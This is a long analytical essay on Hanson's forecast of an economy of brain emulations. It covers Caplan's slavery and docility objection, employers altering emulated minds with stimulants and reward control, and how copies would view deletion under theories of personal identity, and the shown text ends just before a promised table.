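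Caplan thinks harsh treatment can make workers productive if they aren't free to quit. He fairly objects that the research covers workers who can leave, and a free worker whose boss tortures him will resign. His own evidence is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked "in the shadow of death" and quickly gave Stalin a bomb. He sets aside the low productivity of the Soviet and Nazi labour camps because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

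The Soviet nuclear programme is a weaker example than Caplan suggests. Spies had given the scientists the American design, and the leading scientists received large cash prizes, cars and country houses after the first test succeeded, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the most eminent, asked to leave the project in 1945 after quarrelling with its chief, Lavrenti Beria, and he lost his institute but was not killed. The Americans had already built the bomb with scientists who could quit. The Soviet case does show that frightened people can do excellent technical work, which is more than Hanson concedes in his reply. But it is not evidence that they did better work than they would have done for the prizes alone.

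The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that pain gets more effort out of people but also makes them anxious and resentful, which spoils work that needs care. Owners would therefore use the whip where brute effort matters most and rewards where carelessness or sabotage would do serious damage. If this is right, better information about ability does not solve the owner's whole problem. An owner who knows exactly how good a surgeon Maria is when she is calm may still not want her to operate on him when she is terrified.

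Owners might not have good information about their emulations either. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey says that owners could know what emulations can do only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay that way for a long time. He estimates that a human who checks on his workers once a day would see an ordinary emulation once every three or four of its subjective years, about as often as a shipowner saw his sailors on the longest voyages. Emulated top managers would run even faster and might do millennia of work between inspections.

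An owner could put emulated overseers in charge and secretly give a sample of tasks to two copies of the same worker to compare the results. But copies of one person think alike. If Ben has worked out how to look busy, his duplicate probably has too, and both would seem to be performing normally. The owner would have to compare Ben with copies of someone else, and would lose the precise benchmark that Caplan relies on. Caplan's method would work best for short, standard tasks. That still concedes a lot to him, because in Hanson's own scenario spurs do most of the work and many of their tasks take about an hour.

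### What the history of slavery supports

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on slavery, and Hanson quickly reviewed it. *The Future of Slavery* describes slavery as a bundle of rights over a person's pain, actions and income, which owners have combined in different ways. Under full control, the owner directed everything and used pain to force people to row galleys, dig silver or pick cotton. Under mixed control, which was more common for domestic slaves and complex jobs, slaves decided many details themselves and kept some of what they earned, and some bought their freedom. Other owners demanded only a fixed payment or a share of income, much as a lender or a tax collector does, and some sold the slave's freedom to the slave or to relatives. Hanson expects most jobs in an emulation economy to be complex, so full control would be inefficient for all but a few. For the rest, he thinks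 ordinary debt would serve employers about as well as ownership.

Robin Hanson also argues that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) replied that the figure for the South is wrong. Slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also disputed the claim that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Some estimates are that low, but when African American interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10% said their father was white. Hansen also knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, as Hanson's summary suggests.

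The correction about South Carolina matters most, because it shows that slavery can be more than a small share of a competitive economy. Hansen also disputes Hanson's account of credit. Hanson had suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why American slaves did not become debtors instead, and he lists stronger credit markets among the forces that will discourage slavery in future. Hansen replies that historians have documented well-developed credit markets in the South, where people borrowed money to buy slaves. Credit can help slaves buy their freedom, but it can also help owners buy more slaves, as it plainly often did in the South.

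The rarity of slavery in the past would be weak evidence about emulations even if Hanson's numbers had been right. By his own account, most slaves were war captives, and slave populations usually shrank unless new wars supplied more captives, because interest rates were too high for owners to spend years raising children. An owner of emulations avoids that expense because he can copy an adult with thirty years of training in the time it takes to load a file. Hanson recognises this when he says that the supply of labour matters much less for emulations than what employers find efficient, but it means that the historical percentages give his position little support.

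The history supports Hanson on the treatment of skilled workers. He and Caplan agree that owners treated slaves in artisan trades and cities better than field hands, although they explain it differently. The history supports Hanson less clearly on docility. He reports finding no data on what buyers paid for it, but the prices he did find give some indirect evidence that they valued it. Buyers in the South paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away. They paid less for slaves whose owners had chosen to sell them than for those whose owners had to, presumably because people choose to sell their most troublesome slaves. Caplan's example of "breakers", to whom owners sent rebellious slaves, also suggests that owners valued docility.

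Another reason Hanson doubts that slavery would spread is that wages would be near subsistence, so owning a worker would bring little profit. How little depends on how close to subsistence wages are. Suppose an emulation's hardware costs $100 a day. If a free worker earns $105, an owner who pays only for the hardware saves $5, and he loses all of it if slavery makes the worker 5% less productive. But Hanson's range for wages extends to about four times running costs. If a free worker earns $400, the owner still profits when a slave does only half as much work. Competition would shrink these profits over time, because owners could keep adding copies until the price of the work fell close to the cost of the hardware. After that, slavery would last only where it produced more work per dollar of hardware than freedom did. Until then, some people could make a great deal of money from slavery and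 would have a strong reason to lobby to keep it legal.

### How much obedience would owners choose?

Hanson replies to the point about breakers that docility could be a huge priority only if emulations rebelled often and at great cost, and then slavery would be a poor investment in the first place. He also notes that personality researchers group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. In the standard model of personality, this cluster goes mostly with neuroticism, somewhat with agreeableness, and with low openness. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs.

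This may be the wrong trait to look up, because the person Caplan has in mind works extremely hard and doesn't complain, which is rather different from being nervous and dependent on others. Such a person has much in common with the emulations Hanson predicts, who are agreeable, cooperative and grateful workaholics. Hanson also gives them a reason to comply apart from temperament, since most of them remember agreeing to the task before the copy was made. Caplan adds that they would have no personal life and no opinions of their own.

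It also matters that employers choosing from billions of people don't have to pick between ability and obedience. Suppose that productivity and docility both follow bell curves and are unrelated, and that employers score each person by adding the two together, with more or less weight on docility. The best 1,000 of 8 billion would then look like this:

| Weight on docility, relative to productivity | Average productivity, in standard deviations above the mean | Average docility, in standard deviations above the mean |
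|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 0 |
| One fifth | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| One half | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Equal | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Docility only | 0 | 5.3 |

Employers who care only a little about docility can give up a tenth of a standard deviation in productivity and get workers more docile than about 85% of humans. Hanson's argument that docility has to be a huge priority therefore applies only to extreme docility. Rebellions don't need to be common for a firm to choose the more accommodating of two equally brilliant engineers, whether the firm pays its workers or owns them.

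The table is just as much a problem for Caplan. On these assumptions, the thousand most obedient people alive would be only average workers, and an owner who insisted on copying them would lose his customers to a competitor with better workers. If docile people are also less productive, as Hanson's reading of the personality research suggests, owners would lose more productivity with each increase in obedience. Selection among existing humans also can't yield anyone more docile than the most obedient person alive. Caplan compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility, but breeders had many generations to produce animals tamer than any wild ancestor. Owners might try to go further by altering the copies.

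In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson asks Caplan to name any workers he knows who are both outstandingly productive and robot-like in Caplan's sense. The most productive people Hanson knows are nothing like that. He could have missed some, because obedient people rarely become famous. But we would expect elite armies or monasteries to provide at least a few examples, and soldiers and monks have friendships and arguments too.

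### Which forecasts would fail if Caplan is right?

Hanson challenged Caplan to check the 90% claim against five random pages. Caplan did so, using only the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and lowered the figure to 80%. Hanson then reviewed the 23 quotations Caplan had picked and set aside four, including one that Caplan said he couldn't judge and two that Hanson thinks Caplan misread. Caplan had rejected twelve of the remaining 19 (63%) and accepted seven.

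Six of the twelve rejections come from Caplan's view that emulations would be robot-like. On this view, they would form groups only when commanded, have no personality "in a human sense", never disagree with each other and never need excuses. Hanson says that without this premise, Caplan would find him only 31% wrong. Two more rejections depend on Caplan's premise that emulations would be slaves who own nothing, with humans keeping all the wealth. Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly. The remaining four rejections, 21% of the 19 statements, concern computer security, innovation and cities. Nineteen statements are a small sample, and Caplan chose them himself, but the audit suggests that about two thirds of his disagreement with these chapters comes from his premises about docility and slavery.

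Emulations could be enslaved without being docile. In a list of objections on Econlib (2016), Caplan calls it silly to discuss emulations' love lives and religion, because we would select robot-like people to copy. Slavery alone would not make it silly, since enslaved people in the American South fell in love, raised families, worshipped and quarrelled, often at great risk. If emulations were slaves with ordinary human personalities, Hanson's forecasts about wages, wealth, voting and clans as financial units would mostly fail. So would his promise of a comfortable retirement, which an owner would have no reason to pay for. His forecasts about friendship, love and faith could still be roughly right, except where owners interfered. Those would fail only if emulations were also as docile as Caplan expects. Neither slavery nor docility would much change how fast emulations run or how their cities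 are cooled.

The risk to humans would also change. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per human year would be about 40%, because so many generations fit into a year. Caplan (2016) reports that Hanson admitted in their debate to a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year, though Hanson commented that he had meant "at most". Caplan thinks selection for docility would remove this danger, and it would if it worked as well as he expects. But if owners enslaved emulations for profit and selected them mainly for skill, humans would face brilliant workers who think a thousand times faster than humans and have a strong reason to revolt.

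## Would employers alter the copied minds?

An employer who can't find the worker he wants among living people could copy the nearest match and alter the copy. Changing a human employee would take drugs, surgery or years of training, but he can change an emulation by editing the numbers in the model. For instance, he could make one type of receptor 10% more sensitive in one brain region, then run the emulation to see what happens. If it becomes confused or miserable, he can delete it and load the saved original. These are the tweaks Hanson has in mind.

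### Why Hanson expects only small changes

Hanson thinks brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. He thinks some brain regions might grow or shrink, but that emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether. They would more probably become less inclined towards things like art, sex or parenting. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, such as those that support social life or that we share with most mammals.

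This is more reassuring about emulations' abilities than about their values, because what a mind wants is a large part of what it values. An emulation with less inclination to be a parent could still look after a child competently if asked, but it wouldn't want to.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to old financial software. If you had dozens of tangled programs from decades ago, but only in machine code and not the source code that programmers can read, you would find it very hard to extract a generic financial system from them. He thinks a generic mind would be just as hard to extract from brains. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles. He pointed out that engineers have already bypassed large parts of the nervous system with a few hundred electrodes and still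 moved a limb. Hanson answered that this one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software, and that programmers who try to tidy up old systems have only limited success.

The analogy explains well why nobody could easily add a new faculty to a brain. It gives less reason to think that weakening an existing one would be hard, because someone who can't read a program can still switch off part of it and check whether the rest runs.

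### Alexander's objection

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks employers would go much further. Hanson suggests that emulations may suppress sexual desire with tweaks that work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, and that many of the most productive might agree to this. In his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses desire, and that he would expect the tweak about ten minutes into the era. He has a point about Paxil, since Angel Montejo and colleagues reported in 2001 that about 71% of outpatients taking paroxetine, its active ingredient, had some kind of sexual side effect. The study had no placebo group and depression also reduces desire, so the drug may not have caused all of these problems.

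Alexander argues that emulation would remove the main obstacles to altering minds. Researchers can't easily open a living brain without harming its owner, and ethical rules limit what they may try. With emulations, they could run randomised trials on thousands of copies and reload any copy that died. They could also alter one small region, whereas a drug spreads through the brain and body. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) had already described similar experiments with the simulated effects of drugs, surgery and genetic changes. Shulman expected most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. The experimenters would delete the failures.

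Alexander's main example is stimulants. The main drawbacks of Adderall are addiction and harm to health, which matter little when the worker has no body and can be restored from a backup. He sees no reason why employers wouldn't keep every worker on a better version all the time. A worker who started wondering about philosophy while drafting a contract would get a higher dose. He also points out that Hanson's book never mentions wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. He argues that if an emulation controlled its own reward, it would no longer matter whether it had leisure, but that if its boss controlled the reward, its condition would be more abject than slavery.

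Alexander thinks employers could use both kinds of tweak to create workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except the task in front of them. These workers would look vaguely human, but he sees almost no interesting difference between their economy and one run by algorithms for other algorithms. Caplan expects employers to look for robot-like people to copy, but on Alexander's account they could start with almost anyone.

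In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. These habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to "repair, reform, and repurpose" them than to start again. He says that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and that a wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help to maintain. He cites Alexander himself as a productive human, since he has a demanding full-time job and still writes long essays. Hanson thinks employers in an emulation economy would want many copies of Alexander, pretty much as he is. He defends this claim only for the early era that his book covers, and offers no assurances about the long term.

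Hanson is right that old habits often have uses that aren't obvious. But our ancestors competed to raise surviving children as well as to get things done. Waking at the slightest sound from his baby helps a father keep it alive, but an employer of accountants has little reason to preserve that habit in a copy of him.

### Do stimulants improve difficult work?

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in people who weren't short of sleep. They found that methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, raised test scores by 0.21 standard deviations overall, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Gains in recall and sustained attention were about twice as large. However, the tests measured particular mental functions, and most jobs need several at once.

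*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. On four separate days, forty healthy adults took methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which. Each day they tried eight puzzles twice, aiming to choose the most valuable set from 10 or 12 items without exceeding a weight limit. The drugs made them work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones with the placebo, and moved about six more items in and out of the set per attempt. But each move improved the set by less. They were about as likely to find the best set as with the placebo, and the sets they submitted were worth slightly less on average.

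People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had done badly tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to more random choices, which most hurt people who had been working systematically. This counts against drugging emulations, because the people worth copying a million times are likely to have unusually good methods.

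Andreas Franke and colleagues got a related result with chess players in 2017. Thirty-nine players played about 3,000 fifteen-minute games against a computer after taking methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo. On the drugs, they thought for longer, lost more games on time, and scored no better overall than on the placebo. When the researchers excluded games lost on time, the players scored higher on methylphenidate and modafinil. An employer could give an emulation more time by running it faster, but would have to pay for the extra thinking.

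Students fared no better in a trial by Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. The 75 students read four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. Those who took only placebos averaged 37.8 points out of 72, compared with 39.4 for those who took methylphenidate before studying and 40.9 for those who took it before the exam. The differences weren't statistically significant, and Sambeth and colleagues concluded that the drug doesn't help.

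But with about 25 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect an employer would care about. The students who took the drug before the exam did 8% better than the placebo group, and the results are compatible with anything from a 4% loss to a 21% gain. Because students differ so much from each other, the researchers would have needed more than 8,000 per group to detect a 1% gain reliably. Copies of a single student would not differ in this way, and if their scores varied by only 5% from one run to the next, about 400 copies per group would be enough.

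The trials so far support Hanson's view, but they tested single doses of a few existing drugs. The employers Alexander describes could test thousands of more precise alterations and reliably detect gains too small for any human trial to find.

### Rest breaks and fresh copies

The evidence on breaks is weaker than Hanson's reply suggests. In 1997 Robert Henning and colleagues asked computer operators at two sites to take three 30-second breaks and one 3-minute break every hour, on top of their usual ones. Productivity didn't change at the site with 73 operators, but at the site with 19 it improved when the breaks included stretching. In 2022 Patricia Albulescu and colleagues pooled studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. They found that the breaks left people less tired, but the average effect on performance was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The benefit to performance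 was clearer for undemanding tasks than for difficult ones.

People still need rest over a full day. Hanson's book, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. At these rates, someone who works for an hour and then rests for six minutes gets about 88% as much done as a worker who is always fresh.

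Employers could keep emulations fresh without altering their minds. Shulman suggests saving an emulation when it is at its most productive, loading a copy for each short task, and deleting the copy afterward. He estimates that this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because no hardware would be used to run emulations that are tired, distracted or asleep.

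This weakens Hanson's argument about breaks, because only the original has to take them. It also removes one of the best uses for Alexander's stimulants. According to *Doping in chess*, a German medical article, stimulants raise alertness and sustained attention more in tired people than in rested ones. An employer who can load a rested copy has less to gain from drugging a tired one. Both breaks and stimulants could still matter in jobs that take months and build on what the worker learned the day before, because the same emulation has to keep working.

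Hanson's argument about wandering minds also depends on the job. If an insurer had 100,000 copies of Ben processing claims, one who let his mind wander might notice that the same garage appears in hundreds of claims, and save the company a lot of money. But the insurer wouldn't need all 100,000 to be capable of this. It could leave a hundred copies unaltered to look for patterns and alter the rest to concentrate. Managers and negotiators would be harder to alter this way, because dealing with people is most of their job.

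### Could a boss use a switch for pleasure?

Giving emulations control of their own reward would probably ruin them as workers. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain and could adjust the stimulation with a dial. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself throughout the day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Employers would have a reason to keep control of the reward themselves, since few would want workers like this.

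In 2002, Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues steered rats by stimulating their brains. An operator signaled a rat to turn left or right by stimulating the part of its brain that receives signals from its whiskers, and rewarded correct turns by stimulating a pleasure pathway. The rats climbed, jumped and even crossed brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid.

The operator could see which way each rat turned, but an employer often can't see whether an engineer has designed a safe bridge. If he triggers the reward whenever a design passes the firm's checks, the engineer will want to pass the checks, and a very intense reward gives her a strong reason to cheat. He might do better with an engineer who cares whether the bridge is safe. Checking is often easier for the short tasks that make up most of the work in Hanson's scenario, so control of reward could work well there, for much the same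 reason that Caplan's threats could.

### Searching for useful tweaks

Suppose that engineers try tweaks more or less at random. On average a tweak lowers output by 5%, and the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Only about 48 tweaks in 1,000 would raise output. But the best of 1,000 would typically lie 3.2 standard deviations above the average and so raise output by about 5%. The best of a million would typically lie 4.9 standard deviations above and raise output by about 10%.

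The engineers would have to try a thousand times as many tweaks to double the gain, but this could still be worth it. If an emulation costs $1 per subjective hour, testing a million tweaks on 100 copies each for eight hours costs $800 million. An industry that spends $100 billion a year on emulated labour would recover that in about two months from the extra 5%. A tweak could also make an emulation cheaper to run. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post suggests that an emulation doing the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry, and that its developers could collect 5% of the wages until someone made a better one.

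The engineers would have to be careful not to mistake a lucky test result for a real improvement. If each test misjudges a tweak's effect by about 3 percentage points, the tweak that scores best among 1,000 will seem to raise output by about 9% but will actually raise it by about 2%. They could fix this by testing the leading tweaks again on many more copies.

It matters much more whether the gains from different tweaks add up. The 48 useful tweaks raise output by about 1.2% each on average, so an emulation with the full benefit of all of them would do about 60% more work. But several might work by sharpening attention, so the second might add little to the first, and the third might leave the emulation too focused to notice its mistakes. The firm might then get little more than the 5% from the best single tweak.

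Some evidence suggests that improving one mental ability can impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) passed a weak current through people's scalps. Stimulating one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic, and stimulating another area had the opposite effect. However, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* reports a pilot trial of caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil that found no losses in other mental functions, although the few gains were small.

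Engineers couldn't test every combination of 48 tweaks, since there are about 280 trillion. They would have to add one tweak, retest the others in the altered brain, and repeat. Hanson's comparison with tangled software is apt because a tweak that helped the original brain might do harm after ten others had been added.

### Values that the search ignores

The engineers in this example measure only output. They would reject a tweak that made Anna a careless engineer, but not one that weakened her attachment to her children without affecting her work.

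Suppose a random tweak weakens this attachment by 5% on average, about as much as it harms her work. If the two effects are unrelated, the tweak chosen for the best output will still typically weaken the attachment by 5%, because nobody has selected for preserving it. After 20 such tweaks, about 36% of the attachment would be left, even if each one had improved her work.

Hanson could again reply that tweaks that damage the attachment also tend to damage work. If so, choosing tweaks for output partly protects the attachment. The table shows how much, assuming that the effects on attachment have the same average and spread as those on output.

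| Correlation between a tweak's effects on output and on attachment | Typical change in attachment from the best tweak of 1,000 | Typical change from the best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −8% | −9% |
| 0 | −5% | −5% |
| 0.3 | −2% | −1% |
| 0.5 | about 0 | +2% |

The best of 1,000 tweaks typically leaves the attachment unharmed only if the correlation is at least about 0.5. A correlation that high seems plausible for patience or honesty with clients. For love of one's children, it could well be negative, because spending time with them takes Anna away from her work on bridges. Even a value that took no time from work would use some hardware, and an employer could save money by removing it if he could find it.

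Nobody has measured these correlations, but drugs people take to improve their performance can apparently change moral behaviour too. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) gave 151 healthy adults methylphenidate, atomoxetine (another attention drug) or a placebo. Participants then rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results, knowing that half the possible outcomes would earn them money. People on the placebo claimed to have won 61% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those on methylphenidate. Kappes and colleagues estimate that people misreported 22% of rolls on the placebo and 6% on methylphenidate. Methylphenidate also made people react faster, but this didn't explain why they cheated less. The result for atomoxetine fell between the other two and wasn't significantly different from either.

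An employer would probably welcome this side effect but would be unlikely to foresee it. When Kappes and colleagues offered 575 Americans a bonus for guessing how the drug affected cheating, only about 12% predicted a large decrease. The drug's effect on cheating still needs replication. It was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and oxytocin's effect on trust also looked convincing until a much larger study failed to find it.

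Electrodes in the brain can also change what people care about. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who had electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. After the operation he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never interested him much, and he went back to his old favourites whenever the batteries ran down. In 2015, Lewis and colleagues reported on patients with Parkinson's disease a year after they had received electrodes in a different area to treat their movement problems. Six of 27 patients said their personality had changed, while 10 of 23 caregivers said the patient's had. Parkinson's and its drugs can also change people, so the electrodes may not have caused all of this. Caregivers reported changes more often than patients did, which is another reason not to rely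 on what altered workers say about themselves.

Employers might not need to alter anyone permanently. A firm could load a copy of Anna, apply every tweak that helps with the next hour's work, and delete the copy afterward. It could use harsher tweaks on such a spur than on an emulation it meant to keep, because damage that takes a week to appear wouldn't affect an hour's work. The firm would keep an unaltered Anna who still loved her children, but copies who didn't would do most of the work.

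## How would emulations feel about copying, deletion and their own copies?

Firms can only use short-lived copies on this scale if the copies cooperate. Hanson expects emulations to be comfortable making spurs, but no human has ever been a spur, and a person's values alone don't settle how she would behave as one. Someone who wants to go on living, loves her husband and keeps her promises might calmly accept deletion at six o'clock or do anything to avoid it, depending on whether she thinks being deleted means dying.

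### One worker and her spur

Suppose Nadia is an emulated translator with fifty years of memories. Every morning at eight, her firm makes a copy of her, called a spur. The original meets clients while the spur translates a contract in an identical virtual office. At six the firm deletes the spur, and the original has dinner with her husband.

The original loses very little, though she learns nothing from translating the contract because she will never remember it. In return, Hanson estimates, using a spur cuts the cost of the work by a factor of two or three. The spur loses at least ten hours of memories. It may also lose the dinner it was looking forward to and every day after that, though nobody at the dinner will notice because the original will be there.

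If Nadia has made spurs on 300 mornings, she remembers being the original each time. Today's spur has the same memories, so it too remembers living on after every previous copying. No emulation remembers being deleted, so Nadia can get used to making spurs but not to being one. Her employer knows more than she does about what being a spur is like, because he can watch how they behave in their last hour.

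A spur that objected could work slowly, plead with the firm or try to escape. Hanson thinks emulations would agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality, so a spur that found an unlocked door would suspect a test. Some of the uses he proposes for spurs depend on their cooperation. For example, two emulations could each put a spur into a sealed "safe", where one spur tells the other a secret. Only a yes or no comes out, which shows whether the listener's original would agree if she knew the secret. This fails if the spurs fight to get out with what they know.

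A spur could also retire instead of ending. Since costs rise in proportion to speed, a spur that worked at a thousand times human speed and retired at a thousandth of it would cost a millionth as much to run as before. After fifty years of making one spur a day, Nadia could keep all 18,000 of them running for less than 2% of the cost of running herself, ignoring storage. But each would experience only about nine hours per calendar year, and the whole era lasts a year or two, so retirement would give a spur little more than one extra day. Keeping them all at ordinary human speed would cost 18 times as much as running Nadia, which is too expensive for routine use.

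### Does the spur survive in the original?

Chalmers writes about humans who upload themselves, but the theories of personal identity he sets out also apply to Nadia's spur. They have different implications for what the spur would lose if it were deleted.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological links to you, such as your memories, intentions and character, whether or not that person is identical to you. Shulman quotes Parfit's definitions of "connectedness", which means direct links of this kind, and "continuity", which means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Chalmers describes a case in which the two halves of a brain go into different bodies and both keep working. Neither of the resulting people can be identical to the original person, because they aren't identical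 to each other. Parfit held that the original person's relation to each of them still contains what matters in survival.

On this view, Nadia at 7:59 should care about the spur's day as much as the original's, since both will be linked to her in the same way. What the spur should think at six is less clear. Nobody will carry on from its last ten hours, so that chain stops. But the original shares its character, its projects and all but one of its 18,000 or so days. The spur therefore loses very little if it cares mainly about what they share, but a great deal if it wants a successor who remembers this afternoon.

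According to biological theories, a person survives only if her brain or body does. If so, the human Nadia died when the scan destroyed her brain. Every emulation of her is then someone new with her memories, and the spur is a ten-hour-old person who is about to die. An emulation who applied the same reasoning to her hardware would refuse to be moved to another computer, which would make her hard to employ. People who hold a biological view are also unlikely to volunteer for a destructive scan.

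On another view, survival depends on a single stream of experience. Chalmers considers continuous consciousness, especially together with psychological continuity, an extremely strong basis for saying that a person survives. The original and the spur have had separate streams since eight o'clock, so when the firm stops the spur's stream, the original's stream in the next office doesn't continue it.

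On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The spur isn't Nadia while the original is running. If the original's hardware fails at noon, the spur becomes Nadia, although nothing in its own office has changed. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on such outside facts. Another awkward implication is that the spur would benefit from an accident that destroyed the original.

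Chalmers leans towards the psychological theories but has no settled view, and he would hesitate before a destructive upload. If he is still undecided after years of thought, a forecaster can't assume that all emulations will reach Parfit's answer. Even those that did might not feel the way that answer implies they should. Parfit admitted that he would never entirely lose the intuition he was arguing against.

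### Is deletion like a forgotten evening?

Hanson expects that when a spur ends, emulations will see it as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as a death. In 1994 he made the same point by comparing it to a forgotten drunken party. Parfit used a similar example, a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the last half hour before sleep. Someone who has taken the pill and is still awake knows that nobody will remember what she is thinking now, but she doesn't usually believe she is about to die.

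One objection to comparing a spur with a drunk who forgets her evening is that the drunk still has a future, and the spur may not. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. He says that if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would die, and the twin's survival would be at best "some consolation". He isn't discussing spurs, but the example fits them well. At six o'clock, the spur may mostly mind losing the next twenty years, and it doesn't help that someone exactly like it will live through them.

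Hanson's comparison with forgetting a drunken evening is stronger for emulations than for people. If there is only one Nadia, and she spends the day translating, the operator could replace her state at six in the evening with the one he saved at eight that morning, on the same hardware. We could say that she forgot the day, or that the operator deleted one Nadia and started another. For humans, we can tell forgetting from death because the same brain continues after the drunken evening and keeps some traces of it. For the emulation, both descriptions fit the same operation. Someone who calls this forgetting needs a reason to call it death if a second copy, started from the eight o'clock state, had been running all day when the operator deleted the first.

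The original has been leading her own life since eight, and the spur could phone her and find that they disagree about something. It is easier to think of someone as your own future if she isn't already living separately and able to disagree with you. This doesn't refute Hanson, but it suggests that emulations might accept a reset more readily than being a spur.

The nearest human experience may be sedation with midazolam, a drug that doctors use for unpleasant procedures. Patients may be awake and able to answer questions but remember little or nothing afterwards. Many people agree to this in advance and are content with it later, which is good evidence about how Nadia would feel at breakfast and at dinner. It is weaker evidence about how the spur would feel, because a patient in the middle of the procedure may want it to stop, and unlike the spur, she expects to go home.

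### What people think now

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, has twice asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. In 2020 it also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each answer. The 2020 figures for the wider group come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

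| Respondents | Question | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 931 philosophers at selected departments, 2009 | Teletransporter | 36% | 31% |
| 648 philosophers at comparable departments, 2020 | Teletransporter | 36% | 34% |
| 1,575 philosophers from a wider group, 2020 | Teletransporter | 35% | 40% |
| 1,016 philosophers from the wider group, 2020 | Uploading | 27% | 54% |

The first two rows also count people who skipped the question, which lowers both percentages. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

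People's answers about the teletransporter depended heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in 2009, supporters of a psychological view said the person survives rather than dies, by 67% to 22%. Supporters of a biological view said the person dies, by 70% to 12%, as did those who think identity is a further fact beyond anything physical or psychological, by 47% to 33%.

Philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about the teletransporter, perhaps because many of them doubt that software can be conscious. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. An emulation that believes it is conscious would not have this doubt about its copies. For Nadia, moving to another computer is more like using the teletransporter than like uploading, because she is software before and after.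 She also remembers going into the scanner, so she will probably feel that she has already survived one transfer. This feeling doesn't prove that she did, since she would have it whether or not the human Nadia had died, but it would affect how she behaves.

Answers to the teletransporter question tell us more about how an emulation would feel before being copied than about how the spur would feel before being deleted. As Shulman points out, the question is about copies who descend from you, not copies who share an ancestor with you. A philosopher who thinks she would survive as the duplicate has accepted a successor who remembers everything up to the moment the machine starts. The spur has no successor who remembers everything up to its deletion.

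There is less evidence about the general public. In a survey of 1,007 people, moral approval of mind uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own existence matters. Earlier research found that people who fear death more tend to approve more. Approving of uploading is different from wanting to be uploaded, but if these patterns also hold for volunteers, they complicate two of Hanson's forecasts. Emulations may be less religious than he expects, because religious people may be less willing to be scanned. And if volunteers are especially afraid of dying, their emulations may make bad spurs.

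### Would it matter if most people refused?

Hanson's forecast doesn't require most people to accept deletion, because the few who do can supply most of the copies. The 2009 PhilPapers survey gives a rough idea of how many people hold a firm view. It had 3,226 participants, including 1,803 philosophy faculty or PhDs and 829 graduate students (PhilPapers). On the teletransporter question, 13.1% accepted survival outright and another 21.4% leaned towards it, while 14.1% accepted death and 15.4% leaned that way (Econlib 2009).

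Philosophers aren't a representative sample of humanity, and accepting the teletransporter doesn't mean accepting deletion. But if 13% of people would make good spurs, and this is unrelated to their productivity, employers would pick the best 1,000 from about a billion people instead of 8 billion. The table shows how much productivity employers would lose, assuming that each standard deviation of productivity equals 30% of the average worker's output.

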